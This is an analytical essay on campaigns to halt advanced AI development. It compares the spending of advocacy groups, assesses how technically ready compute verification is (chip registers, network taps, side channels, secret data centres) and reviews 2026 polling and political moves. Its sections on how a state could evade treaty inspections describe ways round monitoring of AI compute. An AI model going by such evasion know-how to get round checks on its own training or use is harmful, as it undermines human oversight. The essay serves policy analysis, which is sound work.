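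### What ControlAI's forecasts imply about verification

ControlAI states its belief more plainly than MIRI does. Miotti and colleagues call basic awareness the "primary bottleneck", and they blame the lack of progress towards an agreement on experts who worry about extinction but don't say so consistently in public. ControlAI's budget is consistent with this belief, and so is its plan for $50M a year, which includes no verification research even though ControlAI was free to propose anything.

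We can also infer ControlAI's view of verification from its forecasts. It thinks that $500M a year would give a ban about a 30% chance. In the model, *P* cannot exceed *V*, because *W* cannot exceed 1. ControlAI must therefore think that verification has at least a 30% chance of being ready, even with almost no help from its own researchers. If it also thinks that $500M a year would leave only an even chance of enough political will, *V* must be at least 60%. The forecasts are too rough to support exact figures, but the general conclusion fits ControlAI's other statements. Its staff explain to American officials how to design an agreement that governments can enforce, and Miotti has argued that the AI chip supply chain is easy to trace.

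ControlAI's focus on persuasion thus depends on believing both that awareness is scarce and that verification is reasonably well developed or soon will be. Someone who shared its view of politicians but put *V* at 10% would have good reason to change the plan, because no amount of awareness could raise the chance of a ban above 10%.

The group also has a practical reason to specialise. In the comments on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a ControlAI staff member expected its third, fourth and fifth American lobbyists to do at least as well as the first two had at the same stage, because new recruits inherit better materials and can point to politicians who have already signed. If each new lobbyist makes the next one more effective, a small group should concentrate its money on one activity rather than divide it to equalise proportional gains. ControlAI would then spend its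 whole budget on persuasion even if it thought verification mattered almost as much.

It is safe to infer that ControlAI thinks its own next dollar would do the most good if spent on raising awareness, but it would not necessarily advise a university or a government to make the same choice.

### PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute

PauseAI's budget reveals very little that the group doesn't already say openly. PauseAI lists a ready technical and legal framework among its conditions for a pause, so an observer who inferred from its protests that it sees a lack of will as the only real obstacle would be wrong. PauseAI US is closer to that position, since it says that ways to cooperate already exist and that officials have failed to see them. In the model's terms, it thinks that *V* is high, and that *W* is low because officials wrongly think *V* is low. It might therefore see even a technical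 demonstration as persuasion.

The Future of Life Institute's accounts reveal almost nothing about what it thinks is blocking a halt, because they do not list what its grants paid for. Some of those grants help fund work that other groups choose. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits the institute with $412,252 over the years, a total that can include matching funds, and MIRI may have spent part of that money on persuasion or verification.

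The institute's communications also have purposes besides a halt. Its allies in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members could want humans to stay in charge of AI for job-related reasons. Spending on that coalition might be worthwhile even if it did nothing to increase *P*. Aguirre's call for practical solutions is not much more informative, because he did not rank verification against political will.

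The table compares what each organisation says with what its spending seems to imply. The last column gives the conclusion that still holds after allowing for the other explanations.

| Organisation | Stated belief | Belief a reader might infer from spending | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Officials must understand the danger, and governments must also build the means to halt AI | Will is the binding constraint | More persuasion is worth buying, but will is not a strict bottleneck |
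| ControlAI | Awareness is the primary bottleneck | Verification hardly matters | Its own next dollar does most for awareness, and verification has a fair chance of being ready |
| PauseAI | A pause needs public support, political will and a ready framework, among other things | Will is the only obstacle | Very little beyond what it says, because its volunteers and free advertising are suited to persuasion |
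| PauseAI US | The ways to cooperate exist, and officials have not seen this | Will is the only obstacle | Its spending fits its stated belief but would also fit a shortage of technical skills |
| Future of Life Institute | Calls for restraint need practical solutions | Persuasion matters more than verification | No conclusion about verification, because its accounts do not list what its grants paid for |

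All these groups favour persuasion, but their agreement should not count as several independent judgements, because they share audiences, allies and some funding. For example, ControlAI describes a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings as one result of its work, and the witnesses included its own staff, Bourgon of MIRI and Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. People who work together this closely are likely to share assumptions about what governments will do.

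A donor could find out what one of these organisations believed more directly by asking how large a gift restricted to verification it would accept in place of $1M restricted to persuasion. In the example, the answer is about $1M if persuasion works well and about $400,000 if it works less well. An organisation that believed political will was a strict bottleneck would refuse the exchange however large the verification gift, unless it thought the research would also persuade.

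## How close is verification to being usable?

Governments could already verify much of an AI halt if they let their rivals' inspectors work inside their data centres and switched off any chips whose use the inspectors could not confirm. Methods that reveal less to inspectors are probably several years away, and nobody has a reliable way to find small secret sites. How close verification is to being usable therefore depends heavily on what governments will accept.

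To verify a halt that works by controlling compute, inspectors must locate the chips, show that nobody is using known chips for large training runs, and find undeclared sites. A violator has to defeat them at only one of these tasks, and Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible violator will choose the task inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden runs in declared data centres but only 20% of those in secret ones, such a violator would use a secret site and have a 20% chance of being caught.

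### What MIRI's draft agreement would require

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most specific about what inspectors would have to check. It requires approval for new training runs above 10²² operations and bans those above 10²⁴. It also bans more than 10²³ operations of further training on any existing model. Companies have released many of these models openly and nobody can recall them, but governments could still stop people from making large improvements to them.

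The draft also limits equipment. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that an unmonitored cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

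Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register of their locations, chip types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had seen them destroyed.

The research limits cover work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored sites, and more efficient chips. An international technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

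Scher and colleagues believe that this agreement would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. Their technical judgement relies on a fallback rule. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must turn the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Where monitoring technology falls short, owners would therefore lose the use of their chips but would have little opportunity to cheat in declared data centres. The rule makes the claim of sufficiency more plausible, but also makes the agreement more expensive and so harder for governments to accept.

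### Locating the chips

Locating chips mostly requires counting and record-keeping. A government can order companies to report their clusters, then check the reports against sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. Foreign inspectors can then visit the declared sites, check serial numbers and install cameras that would show anyone removing chips. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find the large sites within days or weeks, although moving scattered chips into monitored buildings could take longer.

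The research group Epoch has used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to figures cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Epoch had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, but it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A government that can demand private records should be able to trace more chips than researchers who rely on public ones, but a government that wanted to hide chips could falsify its records.

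New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. Three companies produce nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and most AI chips come from a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants support. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Under the draft, any factory where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing domestic chip industry complicates tracking, but Scher and colleagues still consider it feasible.

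A less intrusive method would have each chip report its location and use over a network. Current chips are not secure enough, and their owners could decline to install the necessary software. Scher and colleagues adopt an earlier estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop features that could withstand a capable state trying to avoid detection. Engineers could have weaker but perhaps workable versions within months. Getting the full version into data centres would take about four more years if it required new chips, or one to two if engineers could modify old ones, for a total of three to nine years.

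### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors can't tell forbidden training from permitted use by looking at a rack of chips. So for training runs that need approval, the draft requires the developer to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the operations it will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must each approve the run in writing, and they may approve only techniques on an agreed list.

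Elsewhere, inspectors would have to rely on physical evidence such as power use, heat and network traffic. They could also limit the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange data much faster than chips that only run one. If inspectors replaced the fast cables between groups of chips with slow ones, the owner could keep serving existing models but would struggle to train a large new one. This method is crude, but inspectors can check a cable without trusting any of the owner's software.

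Its weakness is that researchers are learning to train models over slow connections. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that such methods could let people spread a forbidden training run across scattered hardware, including consumer chips. The draft would ban research on these methods, but people would still know the existing ones.

RAND's study of less intrusive methods, by Baker and colleagues, draws on interviews with 18 experts and describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblower protection, staff interviews, and spying. States could start these quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal and carefully chosen team. The other three rely on security features inside chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors for things like power use. Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around all three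 until engineers make substantial progress.

The security features inside chips have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had passed a demanding certification. If a serious flaw turned up in AI chips after governments had come to rely on them, the owners might have to replace the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices avoid this problem because they can be attached to existing chips, but governments might need millions of them. Devices that monitor all the traffic between chips would also require changes to the hardware around the chips.

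The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues concludes that governments could not verify rules about data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. This seems to contradict the draft treaty, which shares an author, Aaron Scher, with the report, mainly because the two documents make different assumptions. The Oxford report assumes that the rules must cover even military and intelligence computing without exposing its secrets, that training across many small data centres will work almost as well as training in one, and that algorithms may improve quickly. The draft treaty assumes that foreign inspectors can enter the buildings and have chips switched off. MIRI's earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, states that greater access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

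### A system for existing data centres

MIRI's working paper of June 2026 tries to shorten the wait. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes equipment that engineers could add to data centres without replacing their AI chips. It would work like this:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy the data that pass through the data centre's network.
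2. The taps turn each record into a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The other country receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the records.
3. Later, the other country picks some hashes at random and asks to check the records behind them.
4. The owner puts those records into a sealed set of computers with no outside connection, which confirms that they match the hashes and repeats the work to see whether it produces the same result.
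5. The sealed computers release only the answer that both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the job was permitted.

Guards, cameras and sensors would watch the building so that nobody could bypass the taps. Each country could repeat the important calculations on its own, so neither would have to trust the other's processors.

Random checks can work well even when they cover a tiny share of the work. Suppose one job in every thousand is forbidden, and inspectors check 5,000 jobs at random. The chance that they miss every forbidden job is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. This holds only if the taps recorded all the work and the checks reliably recognise a forbidden job, and neither is certain. Cankaya also warns about false alarms, since a stray cosmic ray can corrupt a record just as cheating can. The two governments would need an agreed way to tell which had happened before either accused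 the other of breaking the treaty.

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the 4 million chips in RAND's example, that would be less than $12 billion, ideally less than $1.2 billion, compared with $120 billion to replace them. He also wants it to use parts that factories already make, so that countries could install it in weeks or months. These are targets for a design he published partly so that experts could find its flaws. Nobody has yet built the whole system and let a hostile team attack it.

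He also writes that progress is slow because the field is "bottlenecked partly by a lack of shared vision", as well as by a shortage of people. Researchers have proposed many methods without agreeing on which system to build, and he thinks there is too little time to keep every option open. Funders could ease both problems by paying some people to build one design and others to try to break it. Baker and colleagues likewise ask for research money, pilot projects and hostile testing.

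### What researchers added in 2026

Several projects in 2026 worked on parts of such a system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster, even if the two sides do not trust each other's chips. These records would provide the raw evidence for later checks. The method would not help with undeclared chips, which are outside the paper's scope.

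In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a different source of evidence, the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip while it trained models, ran them and did other work. In some tests, the researchers hid periods of training inside what they had declared as ordinary use, as a cheat would. But monitoring one chip in a laboratory is much easier than monitoring 100,000 chips that belong to a government with strong reasons to disguise its work.

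This kind of indirect evidence, which engineers call a side channel, can also harm the honest party. Power use, radio signals and sound can leak secrets from a data centre, and a rival might use its monitoring equipment to collect them. Cankaya's design includes sensors that would raise an alarm if they detected suspicious signals, and MIRI's governance team has surveyed other defences.

Engineers have made more progress on secure data centres, for commercial reasons. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings that would run AI models while protecting them from theft by foreign states, partly through one-way data connections. According to the report, companies could build these today with proven technology. A country bound by a treaty could run permitted models in similar buildings, but it would also have to convince a foreign government that nobody was training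 new models inside.

Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran a small demonstration of private checking. They inspected each other's code, then ran it on private data without revealing the data. He thinks confidential computing, the technology they used, is good enough to begin checking commercial models. He would not trust it with state secrets, because its designers did not build it to resist a great power. For secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both countries oversee. He expects a complete system to take a few years.

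### Finding secret sites

Finding undeclared chips is the hardest of the three tasks, and smaller sites are much harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

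The danger of a hidden site depends on the training limit. The table extends Scher and colleagues' calculation for 16 chips to larger clusters, assuming that doubling the number of chips halves the time. Large clusters usually lose some efficiency, so the real times would be somewhat longer.

| H100s at the site | How hard it is to find if nobody disguises it | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
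|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Fairly easy | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Hard | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Very hard | 4 months | 320 years |

At MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, inspectors would have to worry about a site small enough to fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Aguirre's proposal, and an earlier one by Miotti and others, set the limit at 10²⁷. Only sites with tens of thousands of chips could exceed that limit within a year or two. The higher limit is therefore much easier to check, but it allows about 250 times as much training as DeepSeek-R1 received. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

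A government that wanted to cheat would also disguise its site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not then rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult. They note that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about. Electricity records are of limited help. The world has between 335 and 1,325 known data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, and smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. A 100-chip site uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions.

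*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers another possible hiding place, the seabed. It examines whether a state could train large models there and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal it. Baker and colleagues point out that such a state might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of underwater data centres, whose employees could report it.

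Informants may be the best chance of finding a well-disguised site. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, not counting staff at Microsoft, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Keeping that many people quiet would be difficult. But a state could choose a smaller and more loyal team, and it will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work. No single method is likely to be enough. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten and gives an example of how a state might evade each.

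Less intrusive technology could eventually make some hidden sites useless. Manufacturers might build chips that stop working properly unless they regularly receive a licence. This would not affect the millions of existing chips that lack such locks, and a determined state would try to break the locks on new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think detection is the task that will fail first as training becomes cheaper. They don't conclude that most research money should go to detection, because progress on the other two tasks may be easier.

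### Cheaper training and research with few chips

The strongest technical objection to a long halt is that training keeps getting cheaper. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says compute is a good thing to monitor partly because leading AI models need so much of it, and the amount has doubled about every six months over the past decade. A halt would stop that growth, but it would not necessarily stop training from getting cheaper.

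The draft treaty cites a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model of a given capability. At that rate, the 16 H100s that now need two years to reach the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations could produce an equally capable model in 81 days after two years of progress, and in nine days after four. Someone cheating today could reach the limit in about six months by using four clusters of 16 chips in different towns, if the slow connections between them caused little delay. The draft would forbid the clusters to work together, but inspectors would have to detect that they were doing so.

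The draft's answer is to restrict research, which is harder to check than chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute required about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A small team might find a similar improvement with a few chips. The draft proposes interviews with AI researchers, monitoring of their employment, and foreign auditors inside the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so inspectors might notice if many of the best-known ones disappeared into a military laboratory. They would be less likely to notice a few people quietly working on a better algorithm.

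AI systems can also do some of this research. The draft leaves existing models in use partly because, in August 2025, its authors did not think those models could obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. That premise is now out of date. In July 2026, according to the American think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. If permitted models can do forbidden research, inspectors have to know how people are using those models as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues say monitoring use would be much harder, and might become impossible as models improve. Cankaya treats secret misuse of a permitted model as the hardest violation for his system to catch.

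A halt agreed in 2027 would be harder to verify than the one MIRI drafted in 2025, unless the technology for checking how people use existing models improves quickly. Baker and colleagues doubt that any verification system could hold AI below a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time to build defences, and think governments could gain more time by limiting chip production and some research. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, so the research restrictions would have to work much better than anyone has yet shown they can.

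### What inspectors would learn

Even an honest government might refuse inspections because of what else they would reveal. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement for the United States and China to declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. An inspector trying to confirm the size of a run might learn how quickly a country could put its chips to use, which data centres do military work, and how a leading AI company organises its training. The same chips may serve both military work and company training runs, so it is difficult to show inspectors one use without revealing the other.

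Better technology may not remove the fear of spying. Daley points out that the AI tools that find forbidden runs in monitoring data can also find secrets in it, and that a rival could store the data until it had better tools. Governments might respond by sharing less, which would leave inspectors less certain. Opponents of the treaty would then demand more access, making governments more worried about spying.

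Cankaya's sealed computers and Harack's neutral data centre are meant to escape this cycle by releasing only an agreed answer. Daley thinks this is the right aim, and reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. He does not think anyone has shown that this approach would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state. He also says that governments, not engineers, must decide how much remaining doubt they will tolerate.

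The draft treaty offers a compromise in which sensitive sites, such as those that belong to intelligence agencies, could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. But the automatic methods are the ones engineers have yet to finish, and a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it at a sensitive site.

### Which halts governments could check now

Whether verification is ready depends on the agreement being verified, so the table includes separate assessments for several agreements. Unless noted otherwise, each assessment applies only if governments accept foreign inspectors.

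| Agreement | Could governments check it now? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No new training runs above 10²⁷ operations | Mostly | A state might disguise a site with tens of thousands of chips |
| No new training runs above 10²⁴ operations in declared data centres | Yes | Owners would have to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not confirm |
| No new training runs above 10²⁴ operations anywhere | Not against a determined state | A hidden site with 1,000 chips could finish a run in 12 days |
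| Either limit, without exposing military or commercial secrets | Not yet | Researchers still have to build and attack the equipment |
| No research towards superintelligence, by people or by existing models | No | The work may need few people and few chips |
| Any of these limits for decades | No | Training becomes cheaper unless the research restrictions work |

The first two rows cover a useful short halt. The largest AI companies train their models in large data centres that governments can already find, and inspectors could stop new training runs there with existing technology. Some small secret projects might continue, but they would start with far fewer chips than the companies had before the halt. During the halt, engineers could install network taps at the declared sites to replace some of the inspectors.

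A halt that lasts as long as MIRI wants would also have to stop small hidden projects and most research. More money for verification would probably help most with protecting secrets in declared data centres, where researchers already have designs to build and test. Nobody has a comparable design for finding a hundred chips in a container, or for proving that a country has stopped looking for better algorithms.

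## Has public persuasion produced political will?

Campaigners have helped bring proposals to ban superintelligence before the British Parliament and the US Congress, but no major government has agreed to a halt. Some of their successes matter more than others. People can see an advertisement without changing their minds, a politician can sign a letter without voting for a ban, and a government can promise caution without giving anything up.

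### How many people the campaigns have reached

MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller, according to the editor's note to *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026). The blogger thezvi reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it had reached eighth among nonfiction titles on Apple Books and second in Britain. Rankings compare a book with others selling that week, so they do not measure how many copies readers bought. By mid-2026 the book was available in seven translations.

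Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a post of the same name. The post lists admirers as different as the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. It also mentions that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026, and one reader in Congress may matter more than thousands elsewhere.

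*The AI Doc* is a documentary that MIRI promoted but did not make, though the film-makers interviewed two of its staff. In its mid-year update, MIRI reported that the film had sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days in cinemas. The film-makers told MIRI that the average documentary earns less than that in its whole run, but it is only about one ticket for every 3,300 American adults. MIRI admitted that the film had not reached "a critical mass" and urged supporters to recommend it to their friends once it was streaming on Peacock.

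The "Do not accept" campaign was less than a month old in early December 2026, too new for useful audience figures. Signing its online refusal requires an email address, so that each person is counted only once. MIRI will therefore have a count of people who chose to sign, which is better evidence than a count of people who walked past a billboard. But many signers will have agreed with MIRI before they saw the campaign.

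### What the public wants

In the most favourable recent poll, 68% of likely US voters supported a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and 25% opposed them. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 people about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans supported the proposal.

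Other polls that autumn had different questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered the threat to human survival, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarised the Associated Press-NORC poll. Just before the elections, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) described a survey about companies that build superintelligence.

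| Poll and publication date in 2026 | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, 9 September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pausing advanced AI until rules exist, and banning superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| CBS News, 18 September | Americans | Slowing or stopping AI development | Slow it, but do not stop it |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Americans | AI as a possible threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
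| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Americans | Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% support |
| AP-NORC, 8 October | Adults | Priorities for the US government | About 80% want it to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control |
| Survey described by Mousicos, 30 October | Voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | More than half oppose it |

The CBS and Data for Progress results are compatible, because someone can want ordinary AI to advance more slowly and also want superintelligence never to exist. MIRI's draft treaty would go further by stopping the development of more capable general-purpose AI for as long as the danger lasted, which is close to what the CBS respondents rejected.

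Wording probably matters more than sampling error, which is about three percentage points for a poll of 1,300 people. Data for Progress asked about a pause and a ban together, so people who liked only one of them may have approved the package. Support might also fall if the question mentioned the benefits people would lose or the possibility that China would carry on. The word "superintelligence" has also become less clear, because the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI since the end of September. A voter asked about it in October might have had ordinary chatbots in mind.

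The table shows the most support for independent safety standards, which companies could meet while continuing to build more capable systems. Quinnipiac also found much more worry about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, which is the danger a campaign for a halt has to persuade people of.

These polls measure how many people agree with a proposal, but politicians also need to know how many would base their vote on it. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes in the US elections, except in some local races and ballot measures. ControlAI plans to make superintelligence one of the ten most prominent political issues in the United States, and the elections give little sign that this has happened.

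### Whether campaigns change minds

A poll taken after a campaign cannot show how many people the campaign persuaded. The most direct evidence comes from a talk Soares gave at Harvard about the book, where organisers surveyed people's views on extinction risk before and after. MIRI wrote that, according to the results, the talk "made waves". Its update does not give the size of the change or the number of people who answered.

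Even a large change would be hard to generalise from. People who attend a talk about human extinction are already curious about it. They have just heard an articulate speaker go unchallenged, and some may give the answer they think he would like. A second survey three months later would be more informative, particularly if it included people who wanted to attend but could not get a seat.

MIRI could also estimate the effect of its advertising in New York by polling people there and in similar cities without the advertisements, before and after the campaign. Without the comparison cities, a campaign that had no effect could look successful because opinion was rising anyway. If the campaign raised support for a ban by two percentage points, MIRI would have to question close to 20,000 people in each of the four polls to have an 80% chance of telling the effect from random variation. An ordinary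 poll of 1,000 people could therefore miss a worthwhile effect. Interviewing the same people before and after the campaign would greatly reduce the number needed.

### What politicians have said

ControlAI has the clearest record with politicians. Its best-known total is the 125 British politicians who signed its general statement, but signatories to a later letter asked for more. In that letter, which ControlAI published in September 2026, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a particular bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

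The bill, introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. Sobel used a procedure that lets an ordinary member argue briefly for a new law. Such bills seldom pass without government support, and the government said this one was not the right approach. About one parliamentarian in twenty signed the letter, which is impressive for a campaign with so few staff but far too few to overrule ministers.

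In the United States, Sanders held an online forum in April 2026 on "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". He told viewers that there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate. He compared the agreements he wanted with nuclear treaties and cooperation on pandemics.

By September, Sen. Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also make it US policy to seek agreements that prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the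 first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, and the bill's level of support was unclear.

The definition in Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* could cause trouble if Congress ever took the bill seriously. It covers any system that can match human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president said might already count as artificial general intelligence. A company could therefore argue that the bill bans products already on sale. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, is designed to leave existing products in use.

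Sanders wanted other politicians to commit themselves too. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now", he told Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. A month earlier, likely Democratic presidential candidates had avoided the question, according to the headline of Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

The same Axios article gives a reason to think politicians could change their minds quickly. When Sanders became the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on new data centres, in late 2025, most Democrats who were asked about the idea rejected it. By August 2026, candidates from across the political spectrum were calling for state-level pauses.

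In the November elections, voters went further and sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, as Political Wire reports in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026), citing a CNBC count. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Fewer data centres would make it somewhat harder to train large models, but votes based on these concerns don't show support for a treaty with China.

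Democrats also won both houses of Congress. Candidates in both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Transformer reported that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, and thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need President Trump's signature, and Sanders would have to reintroduce his bill in the new Congress.

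### What governments and companies have agreed to

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, and China's account referred to keeping AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump gave no details. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), noted that no written statement from the talks included this second agreement.

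The meeting matters because any halt would need both countries, and their leaders have now publicly accepted that AI is a subject for agreements between them. It resembles the first stage of MIRI's gradual route, in which the two governments promise to avoid certain dangerous uses. But neither leader offered to limit training or admit inspectors, which are the difficult steps that need political will.

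At home, Trump had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with AI companies on 29 September. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Auditors could help regulators by examining a company's safety claims, but they would not stop the company from training a more powerful model or give a rival country a new way to check what American companies were doing.

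AI companies have begun to talk about slowing down. MIRI reported that in June Anthropic said it would welcome a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI so that society and alignment research could catch up. *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September for "pacing the frontier", and that the heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, said they agreed. At the end of November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only when safeguards are adequate. The Next Web describes their plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

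The OpenAI plan could still end in superintelligence even if every company accepted it. The companies also have not yet agreed on how to measure a model's abilities. OpenAI suggested measuring how well the model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this would miss much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game.

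Anthropic's record shows how fragile a company's promise can be. According to the website *Do not accept*, Anthropic pledged in 2023 to pause development that it could not make safe, then dropped the pledge in 2026, arguing that pausing made no sense if rivals kept racing. A company in this position may sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. The table compares these steps with MIRI's draft treaty.

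| Step | Would it stop more capable AI? | Is it binding? | Could a rival state check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump-Xi talks | No | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's support for an option to pause | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Only until safeguards were adequate for the next limit | No | Not without an agreed measure |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Yes, in the United States | Only if it became law | Only under later agreements |
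| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, in every member state | Only if states joined | Yes, through inspections |

### Campaigns were one cause among several

Americans were uneasy about AI before the most alarming events of 2026. In February and March, 65% of 1,330 adults surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In May, 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll thought AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). An AP-NORC poll in the autumn put the figure at 64% (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026), and *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) puts it at about half of voters. The pollsters used different samples and questions, so the lower autumn figures do not prove that worry fell, but they don't show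 a sudden rise either.

MIRI's book came out before all these polls, so it could have contributed to the unease, but MIRI's campaigns probably reached too few people to explain much of it directly. If *The AI Doc* had converted one person for every ticket sold in its first ten days, and each of them had converted ten others, the total would be about a third of 1% of American adults, which would barely change national opinion.

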